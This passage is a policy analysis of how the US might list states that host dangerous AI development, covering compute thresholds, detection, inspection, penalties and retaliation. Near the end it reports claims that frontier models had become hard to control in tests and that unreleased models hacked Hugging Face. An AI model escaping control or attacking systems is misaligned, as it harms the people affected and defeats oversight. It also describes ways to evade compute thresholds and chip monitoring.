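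The 30-day notice is the part of the wrongful-detention Act most worth copying for AI. A listing government could tell a host state which project it considers dangerous and why, and set a deadline for the host to investigate or stop the work. After that, the host could no longer claim it did not know. The notice would also give an innocent state a chance to reply before it was listed, which the terrorism statutes do not require. The deadline would have to be longer than 30 days, because a government can free a prisoner quickly but may need months to find out what a developer is training.

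## Defining and proving that a state hosts dangerous AI work

The closest model in US law for the trigger of an AI host-state list is the definition of a terrorist sanctuary. An AI version might let the Secretary of State list a state when four conditions hold:

1. Someone uses the state's territory to train, modify or run a dangerous AI system, or to direct that work.
2. The system is dangerous because it could help cause mass casualties, or harm on a similar scale, outside the state's borders, and its developer lacks safeguards that would reliably prevent this.
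3. The government expressly consents to the work or, with knowledge, allows, tolerates or disregards it.
4. The government has not stopped the work or made it safe within 90 days of a written notice identifying the project.

This wording is hypothetical. The third condition adapts the sanctuary definition, and the fourth adapts the notice in the wrongful-detention Act. Unlike the terrorism list, the draft does not require repeated conduct, because one project could cause the harm.

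### Four ways to define danger

The second condition is the hardest to apply. A government could judge AI work dangerous based on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, missing safeguards, or harm that has already happened.

| Basis | When officials could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Only a rough guide to what a model can do |
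| Measured capability | After training, with access to the model | Comes late, and tests can miss abilities |
| Missing safeguards | At any stage | No agreed standard |
| Actual incidents | After harm | Too late for the worst cases |

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 also used compute thresholds to decide who had to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Both systems relied on developers and cloud companies to report their own figures.

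Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to build AI far more capable than people, proposed stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that already existed when the treaty began, the ban would start at 10²³ FLOP.

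Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on capability, but they chose one on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. A numerical limit also leaves governments less to argue about. They compare the compute limit to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

But a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover much ordinary AI. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, according to the same proposal. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. If exceeding the threshold were enough for a listing, the Secretary could list countries for hosting models that people around the world use for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

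The threshold would also miss some dangerous work. Ansari describes several ways around it, such as fine-tuning a powerful existing model or letting a model do more computing each time someone uses it. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities using about 3 per cent as much training compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post by the AI research group Epoch AI.

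Measured capability is closer to what a listing government cares about, but measuring it requires access to the model, which a foreign government would rarely have before release. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), also from MIRI, warns that standard tests often miss important abilities and that experts struggle to translate results into a level of risk. A model is clearly dangerous if it gives testers working instructions for a biological weapon, but it may be dangerous even if it doesn't, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

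Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is wider. It includes models that could substantially help build a dangerous successor, and models that someone could modify to do either kind of harm. The good reason for this is that a government that waits for the final model may act too late. But leading companies are already trying to automate AI research, so this definition could classify the most advanced AI work in any country as dangerous.

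Looking for missing safeguards would let officials distinguish careful from reckless developers of equally powerful models. But the draft's requirement that safeguards "reliably prevent" mass harm is probably too strict. Scher and colleagues noted in November 2025 that it was still relatively easy to get frontier models to produce material their developers had tried to block. If no developer can meet the standard, the Secretary can freely choose whom to list. A fairer rule would name minimum safeguards that some developers already have, such as outside testing and protection against model theft.

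Incidents provide the strongest evidence and are the nearest equivalent to the attacks behind many terrorism listings. Evidence from a disaster comes too late to prevent it, but smaller incidents could give warning. For example, police might arrest someone who had used a model to plan a poison attack, or thieves might steal a dangerous model from a developer.

The best trigger would combine these measures. If a project exceeded a compute threshold, officials would ask the host government about it, but that would not be enough to list the state. To list it, the Secretary would need evidence of either an incident or a dangerous capability combined with a missing safeguard. A project below the threshold could still qualify on that evidence alone.

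### What 1,000 chips can do in a month

Consider a site with 1,000 AI chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose the site achieves 40 per cent of its maximum speed:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

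Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is:

4 × 10¹⁷ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

The site would therefore reach the level the draft treaty bans in about a month, and the EU's threshold in about ten months. Scher and colleagues calculated that 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 11.7 days. They assumed that the chips ran at 50 per cent of their peak speed and used 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

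This site would be easy to overlook from outside. A warehouse with a good power connection and large cooling units on the roof could hold the chips. They would draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which is about as much as several hundred American homes use and less than many ordinary factories use. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, the chips would have cost about $31 million in 2025.

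Larger sites reach the threshold faster but are easier to find. The times below assume the same chip speed and 40 per cent use, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard a site of each size would be to find.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
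| 100 | 290 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |

A fixed compute threshold also misses increasingly capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The February 2026 Epoch AI post puts the fall in compute needed for a given capability at about tenfold a year, but this is a guess, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

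If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold a year, a model that takes 1,000 chips a month to train today could be trained in a month on 100 chips next year and on ten the year after. To keep catching models of that capability, a government would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years, and would then be looking for sites that could fit in an office.

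Other estimates would change the timing a good deal. At the rate estimated in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the same hundredfold fall would take about 13 months. But that estimate combines trend lines using subjective weights, and Epoch AI cautions that such lines often rest on only a handful of models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated efficiency gains of about threefold a year, which would make the fall take around four years. That study measured the cost of running models rather than training them, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

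Small sites may also benefit less than these averages suggest. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared an older type of model with the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 in a very small training run, and by a factor of 26 in a run roughly 30 times larger. If other improvements work the same way, estimates based on frontier progress will overstate what someone can do with ten chips.

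Officials would have to update the threshold regularly. An update could put a host government in violation even if nothing on its territory had changed, so the government would need notice of each new limit and time to adjust.

### Which state is the host

AI projects often cross borders. Under the draft trigger, a state is a host if the computers are there or if people direct the work from there. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty is broader. It would forbid governments to assist banned research in many ways, including hosting, funding or supervising it, or supplying chips. They had in mind a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Four hypothetical cases show how the narrower draft trigger would work.

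In the first case, a company registered in Ireland employs engineers in Canada, who train a dangerous model on 1,000 rented chips in Norway. A Brazilian customer pays for the work. Canada and Norway are both hosts. Registration alone does not make Ireland a host, but Ireland would become one if the company's directors ran the project from Dublin. Brazil is not a host either.

The broader approach would also give duties to Ireland, which could act against the company, and Brazil, which could block the payment. But listing all four countries over one project would punish some that had little control over it. It makes more sense to send the first notices to Norway, which can switch off the computers, and Canada, which can stop the engineers from moving to another site.

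In the second case, a South Korean laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. People in 90 countries download them. Testers then discover that the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Read literally, the draft could make all those countries hosts, because their governments would know that people were running the model and would mostly do nothing about it. A usable trigger must exclude ordinary use of public weights. South Korea could stop the laboratory from publishing another such model, but it could not recall this one. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using public models, but think they could prevent large modifications. That is one reason for their lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training, which the site with 1,000 chips would reach in about three days.

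In the third case, a company hides 1,000 smuggled chips in a warehouse in a country with a weak police force. The government doesn't know about it, so the country does not meet the third condition. When a foreign government sends a notice, the police search for the site but fail to find it. The work continues past the deadline, which satisfies the fourth condition. But a government that is genuinely searching is not tolerating or disregarding the work, so the Secretary should not list the country. If the draft relied on the deadline without the knowledge test, it would punish a government for failing to stop work that it might be unable to stop.

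In the fourth case, a government invites developers to carry out a risky project at a national laboratory, where inspectors watch the training and can stop it. The government has expressly consented, so the decision to list the state depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. The United States used the terrorism list to penalise Cuba over the Colombian peace talks, even though Cuba was a helpful host. To avoid repeating this, the draft could protect from listing any state that lets foreign experts check its supervision.

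### Proving what the government knew

Official approval of a data centre's construction, power connection or chip imports would show only that the government knew the site existed. Better evidence that it knew about the dangerous work would be a licence describing the project, a subsidy for it, or a regulator's warning to a minister.

A finding that a state hosts dangerous AI work should treat the government's knowledge of the work separately from its actions, because a government that knows a lot about the work may also be doing a lot to address it. The sanctuary reports required by the U.S. Code make the same separation, but the law on those reports includes no guidance on how to prove knowledge.

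A knowledge test can also give governments a reason to stay ignorant, because a ministry that never asks AI companies what they are training can honestly deny knowing. The written notice would rule out that denial, but it would need enough detail for the host to check, such as the site's location and the reasons for thinking the model dangerous. Those details could reveal that the information came from a spy or an intercepted message. They could also reach the developer, who might move the model before inspectors arrived.

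Sending the notice privately would reduce these risks and help the host cooperate without embarrassment. The law on terrorism reports similarly lets the Secretary classify some information about a country's cooperation when secrecy would make that cooperation more likely.

A more serious flaw in the draft's deadline is that training could finish before it expires. The site with 1,000 chips could finish in 30 days, two months before a 90-day deadline. By the time the host had to respond, the finished model could be anywhere.

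Scher and colleagues propose much shorter deadlines. A government accused of breaking their treaty would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's governing council ordered an inspection, the government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. These deadlines would bind only states that had agreed to inspections in advance. A state outside such a treaty might need a court order to enter a private data centre.

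The draft trigger would therefore work better with two deadlines, such as ten days for the host to pause the work and 90 days to complete its investigation. A mistaken notice could halt an innocent developer's work for up to three months, so the accusing government would need good evidence even to ask for a pause.

### What intelligence, chip tracking and inspection can show

Foreign intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 or more chips. Satellite images can show the buildings, substations and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. For smaller sites, Scher and colleagues rely mostly on the host's own authorities, which can require owners to register their chips, examine sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. A government that accuses another over a site with 1,000 chips might therefore need the accused government's help.

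High electricity use can be a sign of a large computing site, but it cannot show what the computers are doing. Climate simulations and financial modelling can also use a lot of power. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as AI training. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters, which use so much electricity that a state could disguise a large data centre as one.

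Cloud companies hold more useful records, because they track which customers use which chips and for how long. Software has identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also split a project between several cloud companies, and a developer with its own chips does not appear in these records.

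Chip tracking could show where hardware has gone. In one method, a server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would show where a chip was but not what it was doing. Barnett notes that the owner must not be able to switch the tracking off.

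Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 100 sites of 1,000 chips each.

A counter inside each chip could measure training compute directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure counters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

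For now, inspection is the most practical way to learn what a site is training. Inspectors can read the code, check the logs and rerun part of the training to see whether the results match. Ansari considers data centre inspections feasible today, although they require many skilled people and cannot provide constant coverage. Governments would also resist them at military sites, where some of the most worrying projects might be.

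All of these methods work better on training than on the use of a finished model. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The draft trigger covers running a dangerous model, but outsiders could rarely prove that someone was doing so unless an employee told them. Scher and colleagues propose protecting such informants from retaliation and offering them asylum. An AI list would probably depend on informants too.

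The evidence for a listing would therefore often consist of a large site, a developer with the right skills, and secret reports about what was happening inside. That is enough to justify asking for an inspection, but it is weak support for severe penalties, particularly after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. If a state refused an inspection without offering any other way to check, an AI version of the milder "not cooperating fully" label would fit better than a finding that it hosted dangerous work.

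### What six months could mean for a trained model

If an AI list used the terrorism list's six-month test, "support" could mean allowing dangerous training, allowing someone to run the finished model, or allowing the developer to keep its weights, which are very different things to check.

A halt in training is the easiest to verify. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were switched off and return at short notice to make sure they stayed off. But a pause might not set the developer back much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a year, a developer that resumed training after a six-month pause could use new methods from elsewhere to reach the same result with about a third of the compute.

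Proving that nobody is running the model is much harder, because a few chips in an unmarked room may be enough. Inspectors could watch the developer's known computers, but not every computer in the country.

There is currently no way to prove that a model's weights have been deleted, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second. Training also routinely creates many copies, because developers spread the model across many chips and save versions as they go. Even a perfect log might not be enough to prove deletion, since someone with access to the hardware could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from it, and this would be easiest for the developer.

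A state that had deleted every copy of a model therefore could not prove it. If removal from the list required proof of deletion, states that had hosted a finished model could never qualify, and their governments would have little reason to cooperate. A state that stopped a project before training ended would be in a better position, although the developer could have kept a partly trained copy and might finish the work later.

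A more realistic test would look at the government's conduct. The President might certify that for six months the host had:

- kept the project closed or under agreed safeguards, with inspectors confirming this
- destroyed or locked away every copy of the weights that it could find
- made it a crime to keep or share a hidden copy, and protected people who reported one
- admitted inspectors at short notice, and promised to continue after leaving the list

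A dishonest government could pass this test while hiding a copy. That is a weakness, but demanding impossible proof would not remove the copy either. The promise of continued inspections would give the Secretary a clear ground for relisting the state if it later shut the inspectors out or if a hidden copy appeared. North Korea's broken nuclear promises gave the United States no such ground in 2009.

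The test would also need a review date, perhaps two years after the listing. By then other developers might be able to build an equally dangerous model with a hundredth of the original compute. The old weights would still be as dangerous, but penalising one country for having hosted them would do much less to keep such a model from people who would misuse it.

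## What penalties would affect an AI host state

Most penalties that come with a terrorism listing would do little harm to a rich country with a serious AI project. Such a country usually receives no American aid, does not borrow from the World Bank, and earns too much to qualify for tariff preferences.

The arms ban would hurt some possible hosts badly and others not at all. The United States has barred arms sales to China since 1989, so the ban would not affect it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which are planning very large data centres, fly American fighter jets and need American parts to keep them flying. But they are security partners, so an American government would be reluctant to list them.

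The financial penalties would hurt American companies too. Firms with data centres in a listed country would lose the US tax credit for taxes paid there. A ban on dealings with the government could also cut off state-owned developers such as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) points out that the United States made its AI deals in the Gulf partly to bring Gulf investment into American-led AI.

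### Who makes the chips

Export controls would matter most, because a large AI project needs thousands of specialised chips and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at about 70 per cent in mid-2025, and common estimates put its share of the most advanced chips at around 90 per cent.

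TSMC's suppliers are just as concentrated. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

The United States can restrict many foreign-made chips because companies make them with American technology. But most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, and the chipmaking equipment company ASML is in the Netherlands, so a penalty on a host state would work much better with those governments' help.

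Export controls on advanced chips appear to hurt Chinese AI developers. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

### US chip rules in late 2026

The United States began restricting AI chip exports to China in October 2022. The latest version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now generally needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to:

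- countries in three existing control groups, which include China, Russia, Vietnam and the Gulf states
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale
- any company, wherever it is, whose parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China
- any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a lot of computing power to such a company

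The bureau added the five named countries because it thought smugglers or front companies were likely to divert chips from them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

The bureau also promised to watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. It would consider restricting imports from them, requiring more licences, or lowering their status in the export control system. This comes close to the sanctuary test, because it threatens a state with penalties for what private companies do on its territory.

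US chip export controls depend on who receives the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of advanced AI, but a Brazilian company could train a dangerous model on properly licensed chips without breaking the new limits on Chinese customers. A list of AI host states could use the same penalties, but it would need to base them on the dangerous AI work a state hosts.

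### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest thing so far to a country list for AI was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. It sorted the world into three groups. The numbers below are in H100s, the Nvidia chip used in the earlier example of a 1,000-chip site.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national cap |
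| Middle group | About 150, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE | About 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, with additional allowances for approved companies |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

A government in the middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the cap, so a single buyer could have equipped the 1,000-chip site without using any of its country's allowance.

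The rule also controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Nvidia objected that the rule would hand foreign markets to competitors. The European Commission objected that it split the EU's single market, with ten member states among the close allies and 17 in the middle group. Poland and Switzerland, which had done nothing in particular to deserve a cap, found it hard to see why they faced one. The United States had grouped countries by how far it trusted them to protect chips and keep them from China, so a country could be placed in the middle group without being accused of misconduct.

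Supporters reasonably replied that buyers get chips wherever they can, so controls that cover only China encourage Chinese companies to use computers in other countries. The November 2026 rule addresses the same problem, though it covers far fewer countries.

Companies did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked Congress's auditors whether that press release was itself a rule, the law firm Pillsbury reported.

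The Commerce Department sent a replacement rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November. During this time it was unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on 31 May that they did, but officials disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap in the rules, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

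The Diffusion Rule never really operated, so nobody can tell whether its caps would have worked. Its early end does show how much opposition a list provokes when it ranks some friendly countries below others. A list of a few AI host states would avoid most of that opposition, but each listed state would have more reason to resist.

### Cloud access and American models

A host state that cannot import chips can rent them abroad. For years American export law barely restricted this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau's November rule narrows this exemption but does not abolish it.

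The rule covers data centres that supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

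1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, which would take around 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the 40 per cent use assumed earlier. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single data centre. But a customer could apparently stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. The licence requirement also does not apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

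A listing that only required more export licences would leave people in the host state with access to American AI models, including chatbots. The November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, and the bureau has long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server is not an export if the person cannot download it. A president could separately ban chatbot services to the host state under emergency economic powers, but this would mostly punish ordinary users, and the dangerous project could switch to a model that anyone can download.

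The United States can also close its own market. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Losing customers would affect a commercial developer but not a secret military project, which has no customers.

### Investment and visas

Since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI, with rules that combine a country test and a compute threshold. Americans generally cannot invest in a company developing a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10²⁴ if most of the training data is biological. Above 10²³ FLOP they have to notify the Treasury. The government could extend this system to a listed host fairly easily. The restrictions would matter most to start-ups that need American investors' money and advice, and least to the Gulf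 states, which have plenty of money.

Restricting visas for a host state's AI researchers would probably backfire. It might stop some of them from learning techniques in the United States, but it would also keep them at home, where the dangerous project could hire them. American developers would lose researchers too. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had come from China, slightly more than from the United States itself. A better policy would be to offer visas to people willing to leave the project.

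### Suing a host state for AI harm

The terrorism list also exposes states to lawsuits. This could be the most serious penalty for a rich AI host, which is likely to own property in the United States that victims could seize. But existing law would rarely let victims sue a state that had only hosted a private developer.

Section 1605A covers only listed sponsors of terrorism and a short list of violent acts, and section 1605B excludes a government's failure to act. Another exception covers injuries in the United States, but Doe v. Ethiopia (2017) limits its use against a host state. An American in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Ethiopia was immune because the whole wrongful act had to take place in the United States, and Ethiopia's agents had planned the operation and sent the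 spyware from abroad. A state that let a developer train a dangerous model in its own capital would have an even stronger defence. The exception also excludes claims based on policy choices, such as how strictly to regulate a company.

The commercial exception might apply to a state that owned the data centre and rented it to the developer, since private companies do the same thing. It would not cover granting a permit or leaving a company alone, because those are government functions.

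Congress would therefore have to write a new exception. It could reuse the draft trigger's knowledge and notice conditions, so that a host would be liable for choosing to let the work continue when it could have stopped it. Congress would also have to decide who could sue. The terrorism exception covers only injury and death, and the same limit here would exclude a company ruined by an AI cyberattack. Allowing claims for lost property would include that company but make liability almost unlimited.

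Causation would be the hardest part to prove. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a poison that kills people in Chicago. The victims' families would have to show that the host could have stopped the project, that the project produced the model, and that the model helped the terrorist. The developer's records might prove the last point if the terrorist used an online account, but there might be no record if the terrorist ran a downloaded copy.

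Courts applying the terrorism exception require only that the state's help was a substantial factor in the attack and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Plaintiffs need not prove that the attack would have failed without that help. The families would still have a difficult case if the terrorist had consulted three models from three countries. Judges may also hesitate to blame the provider of a general service. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's supporters. That case concerned companies under a different law, but a host state's lawyers would certainly cite it.

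If courts awarded every victim's family the $23 million for grief calculated earlier, a thousand deaths would cost the host state $23 billion, before any lost earnings or punitive damages. Wealthy states would send lawyers to contest such claims and might move their investments out of the United States as soon as Congress passed the law.

Other countries could also copy the exception. The United States hosts many of the world's leading AI developers, so its government would be the most obvious defendant. Obama warned that section 1605B would cause the United States to lose its immunity abroad, and that warning applies more strongly to this exception.

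Space law offers another approach. Under a 1972 treaty, a state is liable for damage on the ground from any space object launched from its territory, even if a private company launched it and nobody was careless. Governments make claims through diplomatic channels, so no state has to give up immunity in another's courts. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half what Canada had asked for. A similar AI treaty would remove the need to prove what the host knew. Victims would still have to identify the AI model responsible, which is much harder than identifying a satellite, and hosts would have to agree to the treaty in advance.

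### Retaliation

A listed host with valuable exports can retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its control lists. The next month, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronics and weapons. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, both governments suspended these measures. The American suspension was for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the Federal Register. China had other grievances at the time, but the episode is strong evidence that it can make the United States back down on an export control.

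China has threatened to retaliate against the November 2026 chip rule as well. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi met on the day the rule took effect but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

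These threats are credible. In August 2026, after two other American agencies imposed restrictions, China tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and put six American entities on a countermeasure list, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

China may soon be able to retaliate by restricting its AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It would also cover the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not access to them over the internet (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The ministry described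 the revision as routine and not directed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). That may be true, but officials who can grant export licences can also refuse them during a dispute. Countries that lost access to Chinese models might then blame the United States for starting the dispute.

### Homemade chips

Export controls also give a host state a reason to make its own chips. The American AI chip controls did not start China's effort to do this, but they have probably made it more urgent. China set up its main state chip fund in 2014, eight years before those controls, and Egan reports that the fund has close to $100 billion.

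China is now willing to restrict imports of advanced American chips to reduce its dependence on American technology. In January 2026 the United States began considering, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan and incur a 25 per cent tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping them to China, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

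China was turning away chips that its own companies wanted, so threatening to withhold the same chips would put little pressure on its government. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers had already taken over much of the home market by August. But China still cannot buy ASML's best chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of one, but it had not yet produced working chips. Until they succeed, controls on chipmaking machines will probably matter more to China than controls on chips.

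Few other countries could follow China in building a chip industry. A Gulf state or a small European one could not do so in time to save a listed project, but it could buy chips from China once China has enough to export. Egan warns that even close American allies have begun to call for computing power that does not depend on the United States.

### Over-compliance and installed chips

Companies would probably go further than an AI listing required, as banks did with Syria. The November rule already gives them reasons to do so. Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers, and those already supplying a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future restrictions. The rule also contains claims about the legality of earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. A Malaysian operator might find it cheaper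 to turn away every customer with a Chinese shareholder, including hospitals and universities.

Over-compliance can also serve the listing government's aims. When the Emirati company G42 partnered with Microsoft in 2024, it wanted American chips badly enough that it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez notes that the agreement with Microsoft did not require either step.

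That influence shrinks once the chips are installed. A government can refuse to sell the next shipment, but the chips already in a listed country will keep working for years. Losing new shipments would hurt a developer that needs newer hardware to compete, but it might not stop one that already has enough chips to finish a dangerous model.

The remaining influence depends on who runs the machines. Microsoft operates its own cloud inside G42's buildings, so it could remotely cut off customers. HUMAIN, by contrast, expects to own and run its Nvidia chips. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with about 400,000 for American companies and 100,000 for G42. Chavez expected the licences to require records of how the chips were used and to let American officials inspect them. Even where an American company runs the chips, the host controls the building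 and the power supply, and could seize the chips in a serious dispute.

The United States has the most leverage before it ships any chips, when it can still make access to them conditional on certification. A listing comes later, after the host has begun the dangerous work and probably has the chips to continue it.

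## Who could keep an AI list, and which states it would reach

The United States can put more pressure on AI host states than any other government can, because it restricts the chips they need, but it is also the largest host. As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best downloadable models come from China. A list that applied the same trigger to every country would probably have to start with the United States.

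Few other countries build frontier AI, and most that do are American allies or partners. Google runs much of its AI research from London, which could make Britain a host too. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a count of significant machine-learning systems released in 2022. The United States had 16 of the 36, Britain eight and China three. Seven other countries, including Canada, Germany and Israel, had one or two each. China has gained ground since then.

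### The case for listing the United States

Whether the United States meets the draft trigger depends mainly on whether its companies' models are dangerous and lack reliable safeguards. The companies' own staff are best placed to know. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

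The companies did not deny the problem in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

This evidence would justify a notice to the US government, but not a listing. The sources were anonymous, and a model that is hard to control in a test may still be unable to cause mass casualties. Mills also reported that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The hack was real, but it did far less harm than the draft trigger requires. Still, if two dozen insiders had said the same about a laboratory in another country, American officials would have demanded an explanation.

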